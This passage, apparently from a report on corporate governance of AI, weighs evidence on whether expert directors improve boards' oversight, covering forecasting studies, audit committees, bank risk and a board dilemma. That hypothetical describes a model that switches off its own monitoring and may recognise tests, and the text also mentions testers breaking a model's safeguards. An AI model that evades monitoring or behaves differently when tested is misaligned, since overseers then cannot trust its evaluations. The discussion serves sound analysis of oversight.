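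The ratings predicted accuracy much less well. Correlations between status and the accuracy of final answers ranged from −0.12 to 0.47, where a positive number means that people with higher status were more accurate. None was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that status is a poor guide to performance. But the groups were too small for even correlations of 0.44 and 0.47 to be significant. Weighting the workshops by size gives an average of about 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.36, so status may have been useless as a predictor or nearly as good as a job-knowledge test.

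Other studies have asked people to judge whether research findings will hold up when somebody repeats the work, which is closer to reading a safety evaluation. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) compared groups with more and less experience of assessing such claims. On the 29 claims with an adequate replication, the experienced groups were right 61% of the time and the beginners 69%. The gap is about two claims, which is too small to be a reason to prefer beginners, but there was no sign that experience helped.

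*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023) also found no relationship between accuracy and education, publications or experience, but numeracy scores and self-reported expertise in statistics correlated moderately with accuracy. The analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense because judging a research claim often depends on noticing a small sample or an uncertain estimate. Directors who can do this might understand more of a system card than their biographies suggest.

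Credentials can also predict one aspect of judgement better than another. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Academic titles, age and type of employer made no clear difference to performance. However, the 54 people who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who had not, meaning their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

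The best-known study of expert forecasts is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected predictions over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules. Doctorates and years of experience made almost no difference to accuracy. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from other fields. The experts clearly beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing, however, and Tetlock concluded that knowledge helps up to a point, after which more adds little.

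It is unclear where that point lies for AI safety. In Tetlock's study, a careful reader of serious newspapers had already reached it. Evaluation reports use technical terms and methods that newspapers rarely explain, so a director would probably need to know much more.

### When does experience produce skill?

Experience makes people better judges in some occupations and not in others. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. They agreed that good intuitions depend on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and people must get enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

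Weather forecasters meet both conditions, since they make a prediction every day and soon find out whether it was right, while long-range political forecasters meet neither. Kahneman and Klein also stressed that the same professional can be skilled at some tasks and unskilled at others, and often feels equally confident about both.

AI safety work includes tasks of very different kinds. The ratings below are rough judgements:

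| Task | How regular is the environment? | When does the person learn whether they were right? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a model's safeguards | Fairly regular, although models differ | Within minutes or hours |
| Predicting a new model's benchmark scores | Fairly regular | Within weeks or months |
| Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold | Less regular, because models and tests keep changing | Months later, if someone checks |
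| Judging whether a model is safe enough to release | Irregular | Perhaps never |

The AISI testers who broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours could tell at once whether each attempt had worked. Long practice with such quick feedback probably makes people good at breaking safeguards. An executive who decides on releases learns much less from experience. A large developer makes only a few such decisions a year, and each concerns a different system. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it can't observe how much harm the release would have caused.

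A release that goes well isn't very informative either. Suppose one executive approves models that each have a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and a reckless colleague approves models that each have a 5% chance. After 20 releases, the cautious executive has an 82% chance of a clean record and the reckless one has a 36% chance. More than a third of executives like the reckless one would therefore have a clean record to cite, and might well believe they had good judgement.

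### How well do AI specialists forecast AI progress?

Forecasts of AI progress offer a more direct test of AI specialists, because other people can check the forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and most are generalists. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared the predictions with what happened. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

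Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Specialists had given an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, specialists gave a 21.4% chance to the result that models achieved, and superforecasters 9.3%.

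Specialists therefore gave the right answer two to four times as much probability. This is a real advantage, but anyone relying on them would still have been surprised. The results are also weaker evidence of skill than they look. All the AI benchmarks improved faster than expected for much the same reasons, so they are closer to one observation than to several. Anyone optimistic about AI progress would have done well, and such people may be more likely to choose a career in AI.

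Optimism makes forecasts less accurate when progress is slower than expected. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI on 246 programming tasks. Machine-learning specialists predicted that AI would reduce the time taken by 38%, and economists predicted 39%. The developers actually took 19% longer with AI. Even after using the tools, they believed AI had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now far out of date, but the specialists were forecasting the effect of technology that already existed, and they were about as far off as the economists.

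AI researchers' long-range forecasts are inconsistent with each other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and at least one is probably wrong by decades.

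Forecasting tests only part of a specialist's judgement. Someone who can't predict next year's models may still be much better than a generalist at noticing that a model's training data included the answers to a test. The forecasting record is a reason to doubt specialists who are confident about where AI is heading, but it is little evidence of how well they would interpret an evaluation report.

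### Does the evidence apply to executives?

The hiring studies covered mainly front-line workers, most often police officers, firefighters, and sales and customer service staff. Some were managers, but Van Iddekinge told BusinessDay that none were senior executives. IE University argues that a chief executive needs "radically different competencies" from lower-ranking executives, because only the chief executive has to manage the board and shareholders. Experience might therefore predict performance better or worse in top jobs than in lower ones.

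Managers' performance is also harder to measure. Sackett and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.46 for ratings of managers, compared with 0.61 for other workers. Noisier ratings make any correlation with them look weaker, but adjusting for this would raise the coefficient for experience only from 0.07 to about 0.09.

People who know more about their job tend to perform better. Job-knowledge tests predict performance with a coefficient of 0.40, compared with 0.07 for years of experience. If experience improves performance only by increasing knowledge, these coefficients imply a correlation of 0.07/0.40, or about 0.18, between years of experience and knowledge. This estimate is crude, because the figures come from different groups of workers and experience may also help or hurt in other ways. But it suggests that a person's record is a poor guide to what they know, which is a reason to test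 knowledge directly.

Range restriction matters a lot for people at AI companies, whatever its effect on the hiring studies. Suppose that knowledge of machine learning correlates at 0.5 with the ability to judge a safety report in the adult population, and that a company appoints only people from the top 1% in knowledge. The correlation among its appointees would be about 0.18. A study of 50 of them would probably find no significant relationship, and a reader might wrongly conclude that people who know nothing about machine learning would do the job just as well.

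On an ordinary company's board, knowledge of AI varies much more. One director may have led a research laboratory while the others have never read a system card. Small differences in experience between qualified people predict very little, but having some relevant knowledge rather than none could matter a lot. A count of AI experts can measure that difference only if its labels separate people who have relevant knowledge from people who have none.

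## Do boards with expert members oversee risk better?

Studies of boards test expertise more directly than hiring studies do, because researchers can compare board members' expertise with what later happened to the company. The longest-running research covers financial experts on audit committees, the small groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts and outside auditors. Research on directors with technology expertise is newer, and its best-known results are about profits.

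### The audit committee financial expert

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 407 requires public companies to disclose whether their audit committee has at least one financial expert and, if it doesn't, to explain why. A company can therefore comply without having an expert.

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of audit committee financial expert* (2002) left the definition of a financial expert to the SEC but required it to consider four attributes: an understanding of accounting principles and financial statements, experience preparing or auditing the accounts of comparable companies, experience with internal accounting controls, and an understanding of what audit committees do.

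The SEC first proposed a definition that few people outside accounting could have met. Companies objected that they would struggle to find anyone, and some argued that a committee member's job is to oversee the accounts, not to prepare them. The final rule, which the SEC (2003) issued in January of that year, gave way on most of these points:

| | Proposed rule | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | Experience preparing or auditing them | Experience preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating them, or actively supervising people who do |
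| Estimates and reserves | Experience applying accounting principles to them | Ability to assess how the principles apply |
| Internal controls | Experience | Understanding |
| How the person learned | Work as an accountant, auditor or finance chief, or something similar | Also supervising such people, assessing companies or auditors, or "other relevant experience" |

An investment banker or venture capitalist could now qualify. The SEC reasoned that these people read financial statements sceptically and know how to question managers and auditors. In Collins and Evans's terms, the SEC had moved from requiring contributory expertise towards accepting interactional expertise.

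The final rule is still stricter than MSCI's rule for AI experts in some respects. The SEC wanted expertise to come from experience, not just education, whereas MSCI accepts an executive certificate. A chief executive who supervises the finance chief qualifies only if they have also helped to resolve accounting questions. One person must have every required attribute, so a committee can't meet the requirement by combining its members' skills.

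A company's own board decides which directors qualify as financial experts. Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005) reports that 91% of S&P 500 boards identified a financial expert in 2004, up from 21% in 2003, and that the number of identified experts rose from 146 to 832. Much of this increase must have been labelling, because many companies did not have to make the disclosure until late 2003 or 2004. Researchers who applied one rule to directors' biographies at a much larger group of companies found a slower increase in the share of audit committee members with financial expertise, from 48.7% in 2001 to 59.5% in 2008.

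### Accountants and other financial experts

DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, studied 702 outside directors who joined audit committees before the law took effect. They measured how much each company's share price departed from its expected movement over the three days around the announcement. Prices rose more than expected when the new member had accounting expertise. There was no unusual price movement for people with other kinds of financial expertise, many of whom qualify only under the broader definition.

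CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that accounting experts brought an average gain of 1.3%, or $13 million for a company worth $1 billion. The gain occurred mainly at companies that were already well governed, possibly because those boards made better use of the new member.

A broad label can hide an effect like this. If half the labelled experts were accountants, and only accountants raised the share price, the average gain across the whole group would be 0.65%, and a study might not detect it. A count of AI experts that combines engineers with investors could hide an effect in the same way.

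Share prices are an indirect measure of oversight because they reflect investors' expectations, not whether the new director caught any problems. Appointing an accountant may also suggest to investors that a company is taking its accounts more seriously. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* also found a positive reaction to financial experts, in 136 announcements between 1990 and 2001. But those companies chose to announce the appointments, and they were probably more likely to do so when they expected investors to be pleased.

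### Expertise combined with status

*Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* (Badolato, Donelson and Ege, 2013) examined misconduct instead of share prices. It covered 29,074 company-years from 2001 to 2008 and identified financial experts by searching biographies for listed terms. The main outcome was an accounting irregularity, defined as an official enforcement action for intentional misconduct or a settled shareholder lawsuit over the company's accounts. Irregularities occurred in 2.8% of company-years.

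Companies whose committees had more financial experts were no less likely to have an irregularity. Expertise appeared to help only when the committee also had high status compared with the chief executive and finance chief. Badolato and colleagues measured status by seats on other public boards, seats on private boards and degrees from elite institutions, and counted a committee as high status only if it ranked above the median on all three. They estimate that high status reduced the chance of an irregularity by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, or 18% to 46% of the average.

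These findings suggest that managers hesitate to commit fraud when directors can both understand the accounts and stand up to them. The combination of expertise and status made no difference to honest accounting errors, which don't involve conflict between directors and managers. Expertise alone made no difference to errors either, although knowledgeable directors might be expected to spot them. It was associated with less use of unusual accruals, which are accounting entries for income not yet received and costs not yet paid. Managers can use accruals to move profits between years, often without breaking any rules.

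The 0.5-point estimate is fragile because it assumes that every committee member is an expert. It combines a 2.1-point increase for high status with a 2.6-point decrease for high status and expertise together, where expertise is the share of members who are experts. If the effect is linear, about 81% of members would have to be experts before high status reduced the risk at all, and the average in 2008 was below 60%.

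In this study, companies with irregularities had more financial experts and higher-status committees than other companies. Badolato and colleagues think this is because large companies attract prominent directors and also have more irregularities. A comparison that doesn't adjust for size could therefore mislead readers into thinking that experts cause fraud. They also checked whether prominent directors avoid risky companies or leave after a scandal, and found no pattern that would explain their results.

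When they separated the types of expertise, combining expertise with status worked for people who had supervised the preparation of accounts, such as former chief executives, but not for accountants. DeFond and colleagues had found that investors welcomed accountants. The two results are compatible, because dishonest managers may not fear the committee members investors prefer, but they make it hard to say in advance which background a board needs. It is also uncertain how much influence AI experts have, and Tufford and colleagues think many boards have recruited them without making good use of them.

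### How expertise can raise risk

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better than other banks before the crisis and clearly worse once it began. This is nearly the opposite of what critics suggested after the crisis, when they blamed banks' losses partly on directors who didn't understand what the banks were doing.

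An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?* (2010), gives more detail on the method. The sample covered between 193 and 322 financial institutions a year, each with more than $1 billion in assets. Directors counted as experts if they worked at a financial institution, had a finance job elsewhere, taught finance or a related subject, or invested professionally. By this standard, 22% of independent directors were experts in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and about a quarter of the institutions had none.

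The researchers' explanation is that experts understood who would pay if things went wrong. Governments insure deposits and often rescue large banks, so shareholders keep the gains from a gamble and pass on some of the losses. Suppose a bank has $95 million in insured deposits and $5 million from its shareholders. Ignoring interest on the deposits, it can choose between two investments:

| | Value at the end | Left for shareholders | Average cost to the insurer |
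|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $101 million | $6 million | Nothing |
| Risky | $112 million or $86 million, equally likely | $17 million or nothing, $8.5 million on average | $4.5 million |

The risky investment is worse overall, because it turns $100 million into $99 million on average, but it is better for shareholders, and a director who understands it well is more likely to notice this. The link between expertise and risk was strongest at large banks. This fits the theory, because governments are more likely to rescue large banks. The published study found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve whatever they proposed.

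The evidence doesn't prove that experts caused the extra risk. Banks that wanted to take risks may have recruited people who understood complicated investments, and those banks might have done even worse without them. In the 2010 version, the link between experts and poor share performance in the crisis was no longer statistically significant across the full sample after adjustments for property loans and funding, though it remained for large banks.

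Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, similarly found that among 200 small German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009, those with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. They suspected that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident.

Experts may also have interests of their own. Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2006), in *Financial Expertise of Directors*, found that companies borrowed more after commercial bankers joined their boards. The extra money went mostly to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities, which are safe to lend to but have little use for a loan. Companies with investment bankers on the board issued more bonds and made worse acquisitions.

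Board expertise has better results in some industries than in others. *The Governance of Risk Management* (Dionne, Maalaoui Chun and Triki, 2015) found that directors' financial knowledge made gold mining companies more valuable by improving how they managed risk, especially when the directors were independent. Shareholders bear most of the losses when a mining company manages risk badly, so a director who serves them has reason to be careful.

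Expert directors are probably better at pursuing whatever goal they already have. This matters for AI companies because shareholders can lose only what they invested, while the public could lose far more in a serious accident or attack. A director who understood the technology well might see a danger that others missed, or might see more clearly how much the company would gain by launching first.

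### Return on equity at companies with AI-savvy boards

The best-known result for technology comes from MIT CISR's count of AI-savvy boards, those with at least three qualifying directors. Woerner and her co-authors compared companies that have such boards with their industry averages on return on equity (a company's annual profit divided by its shareholders' stake) and market value (the total value of its shares).

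| | AI-savvy boards (26%) | Other boards (74%) |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | 10.9 points above average | 3.8 points below |
| Market value | $15.5 billion above average | $5.4 billion below |

The second column adds almost no information to the first, because if a quarter of companies are 10.9 points above the average, the rest have to be about 3.8 points below it.

*AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*, an MIT CISR article for managers by Weill, Woerner and Banner, treats this correlation as cause and effect. It says boards' AI savvy "gave their companies a significant performance edge over peers". Hawkins's article for the news site Axios then described an AI-savvy board as "a major competitive advantage".

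Success could also explain the result, because successful companies can attract sought-after directors more easily. Market values suggest that the companies with AI-savvy boards were much larger, and size could produce part of the result because large companies tend to have large boards, which are more likely to include three qualifying directors by chance. If 18% of all directors qualified and were assigned to boards at random, 16% of eight-member boards would have at least three, compared with 37% of twelve-member boards. The briefing compares each company with its industry but doesn't report an adjustment for size.

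Success may also change what companies put in biographies, which tend to leave out failures. The biographies and the financial results both date from between early 2021 and early 2024, so the profits may have come first.

Return on equity is also easy to distort. Companies that borrow money to buy back their own shares reduce their equity, which raises the ratio, and some report returns of several hundred percent. If 20 of the roughly 725 companies with AI-savvy boards were 400 percentage points above their industry average and the rest were average, the group would be 11 points above average. The researchers may have removed such cases, but the briefing doesn't mention it. A median would have been more informative.

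A further reason for doubt is that the researchers revised their word list after it stopped showing a significant link with performance. In 2019 they had found that companies with digitally savvy boards performed about 30% better on several measures. When they used the same list in 2024, most boards counted as digitally savvy and the link was no longer significant. They then revised the list to emphasise newer technologies such as AI, and the link reappeared.

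Woerner and her co-authors think that ordinary digital knowledge had become so common that it no longer gave companies an advantage. This is reasonable, and a list from before ChatGPT would be a strange way to measure expertise in 2024. But by then it was well known that companies associated with AI had done well, so words chosen that year could pick out past winners even if their directors had contributed nothing. The researchers could test this by applying the unchanged 2024 list to biographies from the end of that year and measuring performance from 2025 onwards. If the advantage persisted after adjusting for size and earlier profits, the case that directors' expertise helps would be much stronger.

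### Profits and safety

Even a strong link between board expertise and profits would be weak evidence about safety. In the 2010 version of their paper, Minton and colleagues found that banks with more experts had better share performance in 2006, when some of those banks were building up the risks that hurt them two years later. An AI company that skipped a month of testing might also report higher profits until something went wrong.

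Boards can improve at using technology without getting better at controlling its risks. Torre, Teigland and Engstam (2019), in *AI leadership and the future of corporate governance*, treat guiding a company's use of AI and supervising its governance as separate competences. They report two surveys of about 400 board members each, one in 2016 and one from 2017 to 2019. The share of companies launching new business models rose from 40% to 58%, but 60% still didn't have a clear view of their digital risks or monitor them. The respondents differed between surveys, so the comparison is rough.

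MIT CISR's interviews also suggest that boards often use technology expertise to pursue growth. One director praised a technology and innovation committee because it spent 80% of its time on strategic questions and helped the company explore new growth. Such a committee could be very useful to shareholders without ever asking how a product might cause harm.

### Cybersecurity expertise and breaches

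Cybersecurity is a closer comparison, because the bad outcome is a breach instead of a poor return. *Inexpert Supervision*, published in *Management Science*, draws on interviews with 20 directors, with and without cybersecurity expertise, about how they oversee the subject. According to the researchers' summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* (2025), directors without that expertise often engage in "symbolic oversight", even when they mean well. In other words, they go through the motions without really testing what managers tell them. The interviews help to explain how expertise might matter, but they can't show whether expert directors' companies had fewer breaches.

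Directors seem fairly confident that they understand cybersecurity. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) by NACD, an association of US directors, 73% of 160 respondents agreed that they understood it well enough to oversee it effectively. Only 27% thought their board would benefit from recruiting an expert. But Harvard Business Review (2026) describes a study of 239 directors on cybersecurity committees at 62 companies, of whom one had formal education in the subject and five had completed training or certifications. These results don't prove that directors are overconfident, because the two studies covered different people and some may have learned a lot at work.

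Studies of actual breaches conflict. In a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Meeuwisse found fewer data breaches at companies whose directors had a cybersecurity background, but other researchers have found more. Companies with expert directors could report more breaches even if the experts do no harm. Companies often recruit a specialist after an attack, and those that expect attacks have more reason to want one. Expert directors may also make sure their company looks for intrusions, so it finds and reports breaches that another company would miss.

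Researchers can deal with some of these problems by recording who was on the board before each breach and comparing companies of similar size in the same industry. They could also look at expert directors who leave for a reason unrelated to breaches, such as reaching a compulsory retirement age. A change in breaches after such departures would be better evidence than a comparison of companies with and without experts.

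### How large would a study of AI incidents have to be?

AI incidents are harder to study than breaches. Companies don't have to report AI incidents publicly, and the databases that collect them use different definitions, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) explains. The paper matched 1,901 incidents to company filings and checked whether each company had already disclosed that type of risk. Researchers could add directors' backgrounds to data like these, but large companies attract more press coverage, so more of their incidents would appear in the databases.

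Disclosures can also become less informative once everyone makes them. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research finding that companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. The link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose these risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. Claims that a board has AI expertise could likewise become less informative if investors come to expect them from every company.

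Serious incidents are also rare, so a study would need a lot of data. Suppose that 3% of companies without an AI expert on the board have a serious incident each year, compared with 2% of companies with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 3,800 company-years in each group. MSCI's sample of 1,120 companies, a quarter of which have an expert, would provide enough data in about eight years. A sample of ten leading AI developers, five with an expert and five without, would take about 760 years.

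For AI developers, researchers would have to use outcomes that occur more often, such as whether a board asked for further tests, how many of the problems found by outside testers the company fixed before release, and whether anyone changed a launch date because of the results. These outcomes are more directly related to safety than return on equity is, but some could mislead. A board that asked for more tests might be careful, or it might not have understood the first set. Researchers would also need board minutes, which companies rarely publish.

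## Can decision-makers rely on other people's expertise?

The directors of an AI company could leave technical questions to staff and advisers, just as the directors of a hospital leave surgery to surgeons. How well this works depends on whether the directors can tell good advice from bad, especially when their advisers disagree.

### The legal protection for directors who take advice

Under Delaware law, the board manages a corporation or directs the people who do, as the state's guide *The Delaware Way* explains. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. *Specialist Directors* says that courts tend to judge the board as a whole when shareholders accuse directors of carelessness, so no single director has to understand everything.

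Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law goes further by making directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on an outsider if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the person's expert competence. As quoted in Shareholder Forum (2014), the law applies the competence condition to outsiders, so directors who rely on the company's staff may need to show only good faith.

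Lawyers disagree about how much the law protects directors who rely on experts. Kitchen, Varallo and Alicks concluded from a case about the software company Selectica that directors who consult qualified experts are well protected. The law firm Skadden (2014) warned after another case, Rural Metro, that conscientious directors may be less than "fully protected". The court in that case found that a bank advising the board on a sale had hoped to earn fees by lending to the buyer. Uebler, in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argues that even directors with a personal interest in a decision should be protected. That would include directors whose shares would gain value from a model's release.

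Section 141(e) concerns only whether directors are liable. A board could follow it and still approve a dangerous model because a well-qualified adviser was wrong.

### The risks of a lone specialist

Appointing an AI expert to the board may not solve this problem. *Board Oversight of AI*, the law firm Debevoise's advice to companies, warns that other directors may defer to the expert too readily and have less incentive to learn about AI themselves. People with deep AI expertise also often have investments in AI companies or commercial ties to suppliers. Debevoise still favours appointing a suitable candidate. It thinks very few companies depend on AI so heavily that they need an expert on the board, though AI developers presumably do.

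Shapira and Nili call excessive deference "authority bias". They cite a management professor's suggestion that Enron's board missed the company's fraud partly because other members deferred to the many who were financially sophisticated. In interviews, people who select directors repeatedly raised the same worry about cybersecurity experts. This evidence is thin because it consists of opinions and a few notorious failures, and cases where a board deferred to an expert who was right are rarely studied.

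Shapira and Nili doubt that directors are safer deferring to a fellow director than to an executive who wants the product launched, because they probably trust a colleague more and so question them less. But a colleague with AI expertise can also help the other directors follow the discussion. *AI focus* (2025), by the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles, describes this person as a translator between directors and other AI experts. Many boards seem to need one, since in a survey it cites, only 38% of AI and data officers said their board largely had the knowledge to respond effectively to presentations on AI.

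The law may also discourage directors from presenting themselves as experts. In a 2004 case about Emerging Communications, a Delaware court held a director with financial expertise liable for approving a buyout at too low a price. The court inferred that he must have known the price was unfair, but did not hold fellow directors without that expertise liable.

### When the advisers disagree

Suppose Lena, who runs safety testing at an AI company, tells the board that a new model isn't safe to release. In 200 simulated tasks, it switched off its own monitoring three times. Omar, the head of research, has since retrained it, and the new version never did this in another 200 tasks. He says the problem is solved, but Lena thinks the model has learned to recognise the tests. Both have doctorates in machine learning and have trained large models. The board consults an outside adviser, Ruth, who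 sides with Omar. She works for a cloud company that will earn money from running the model.

Someone on the board now has to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts, and identified five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert makes;
- agreement from other experts;
- assessments of the experts by third parties, including credentials;
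- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

**Arguments.** Goldman distinguished between claims that anyone can check and claims that only experts can. The directors can check Omar's numbers, but not whether the model recognises tests. If retraining had made no difference, there would still have been about a one in eight chance that all three incidents in the 400 tasks fell in the first 200. Omar's result is therefore weaker than it looks, and the directors need some numeracy to see this, but no knowledge of machine learning.

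For the rest, the directors can watch how the two argue. If Lena answers each of Omar's points and he never addresses what she says about test recognition, Goldman would count this as a sign, though not proof, that she knows more. He trusted quick, fluent answers less, because they may only reflect practice. Omar probably presents to the board more often than Lena, so he could well sound more convincing even when he is wrong.

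**Agreement.** Omar's team may outnumber Lena's, but Goldman showed that extra supporters can add nothing. If Omar believes the model is safe, the value of a second person's agreement depends on this ratio:

P(second person agrees | Omar believes it, and it is true) / P(second person agrees | Omar believes it, and it is false)

If the ratio is 1, the directors should ignore the second opinion. The ratio is 1 for someone who always copies Omar, and also for someone who follows him 40% of the time, if they are as likely to do so when he is wrong as when he is right.

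Suppose the directors start out thinking a model is 50% likely to be safe, and think that Omar would call a safe model safe 90% of the time and an unsafe one safe 30% of the time. If he calls this model safe, the odds triple and their estimate rises to 75%. If ten of his staff then repeat his opinion, the estimate should stay at 75%. An outside team that ran its own tests might agree with him 80% of the time when he is right and 40% when he is wrong. Its agreement would double the odds and raise the estimate to 86%.

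Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested that a novice could treat experts as independent unless there was a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often learn from the same sources. Goldman's view seems right for an AI company, where everyone may have read the same test report and have the same boss.

Credentials don't help here, because Lena and Omar have the same ones. The directors could ask other specialists to rate the two, but choosing those specialists raises the same problem. The ratings might also reflect reputation more than accuracy.

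**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias needn't explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to fund research on drugs that already look promising. Still, the gap suggests that Ruth's approval is weak evidence, because her employer benefits from the release, and that the directors should have taken her view very seriously if she had sided with Lena.

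Lena and Omar are harder to assess. If both own shares, Lena is arguing against her financial interest, which makes her more credible. But her team would also gain staff and influence if the danger were serious. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what novices should do when every available expert may be biased or want something different from them, and suspects that we are usually in this situation. Removing the conflicts of interest wouldn't be enough either, because experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, as Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*.

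Goldman thought experts' **track records** might be the best evidence of their expertise, because anyone can sometimes check later a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right.

Many safety claims are never settled, because nobody can observe what a cancelled release would have done, and a few uneventful releases are weak evidence that Lena's warnings were wrong. The directors could learn more by asking Lena and Omar for numerical predictions about outcomes they will soon observe, such as how long outside testers will take to break the safeguards. After a few years, the directors would have a useful record of each person's accuracy, but it would help them only if Lena and Omar still worked there.

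*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, and argues that we should give up the problem as Goldman posed it. A board can't do that, because it has to vote on the release. But before deciding whom to believe, it could order an experiment for which Lena and Omar predict different results. For example, researchers could suppress the model's internal representations of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. Lena would expect the bad behaviour to return, and Omar wouldn't. If there were no time for an experiment, the board could follow a rule it had agreed beforehand, such as delaying any release that the head of safety testing opposes.

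Both options reduce how much the directors need to know, though someone has to know that such an experiment exists. Lena might propose it herself, but a board that always waits for staff to suggest the right test depends on them to notice when it hasn't been done.

### MSCI's five conditions

Tufford and colleagues at MSCI tried to measure whether boards can use their AI experts. They started from a 2015 model by Hambrick, Misangyi and Park, who argued that a director needs expertise, independence, motivation and bandwidth (enough time and attention) to monitor managers well. MSCI added empowerment, meaning a formal role that lets the director influence decisions.

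MSCI counts an expert as integrated into the board only if they meet all five conditions.

| Condition | MSCI's proxy | Someone it could misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Biography, as read by GPT-5 | An engineer with a three-sentence biography |
| Independence | No ties to management or to interests such as a controlling shareholder | A director who has invested in other AI companies |
| Motivation | $150,000 of the company's shares, or a share-ownership policy for directors | A director who refused shares so as to have no stake in a release |
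| Bandwidth | Fewer than four boards, among companies that MSCI rates | A chief executive elsewhere who also sits on several start-up boards |
| Empowerment | A leadership post, or a seat on a committee such as audit or pay | A committee member who never speaks |

In mid-2025, 25% of the companies Tufford and colleagues studied had an AI expert on the board and 14% had an integrated one, so 56% of boards with an expert had integrated at least one. The share was about 53% at the start of the study, so boards don't seem to have become worse at integrating experts as they recruited more. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that most boards with AI expertise have failed to integrate it.

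The all-or-nothing rule makes sense in principle, since an expert who has no time to read the papers is of little use. Some evidence also supports combining the conditions. Tufford and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which companies had less misconduct when their lead independent director met all four original conditions, although well-run companies may choose such people more often. But the rule also compounds measurement errors. If each proxy recognised 90% of the directors who had the quality it measured, and the errors were independent, only 59% of directors with all five qualities would pass.

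Share ownership is a poor proxy for motivation where safety is concerned. Hambrick and his co-authors used motivation to mean that directors would break with "the general norm of acquiescence" and raise awkward questions, whereas MSCI uses it to mean that directors' interests align with investors'. Suppose a director owns $150,000 of shares, and a release has a 95% chance of raising their value by 20% and a 5% chance of causing a disaster that makes them worthless. The director gains $21,000 from the release on average, and that figure excludes the harm a disaster would do to everybody else. The proxy also favours American boards. Investors who discussed the findings with MSCI in April 2026 pointed out that European companies less often pay non-executive directors in shares, so their directors may fail this condition because of local custom.

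AI experts failed the empowerment condition most often, so the 14% depends heavily on how MSCI measures empowerment. Some of the investors noted that a director can sit on a committee without affecting its agenda or conclusions. An expert who isn't on the right committee can also have influence, if the chair trusts them and phones them before each vote. Better evidence of influence would be a case in which the expert objected and the board changed its decision. The investors suggested looking for signs such as strategic reviews that the board itself had started, which would show that the board was active but not who had persuaded it.

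### What should researchers assess?

MSCI gives a board credit only if a single member meets every condition, so a board with no AI expert gets none, even if an independent specialist reports to it every month. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors mentions this arrangement in his foreword to the MSCI study as an alternative to recruiting an expert or educating the whole board.

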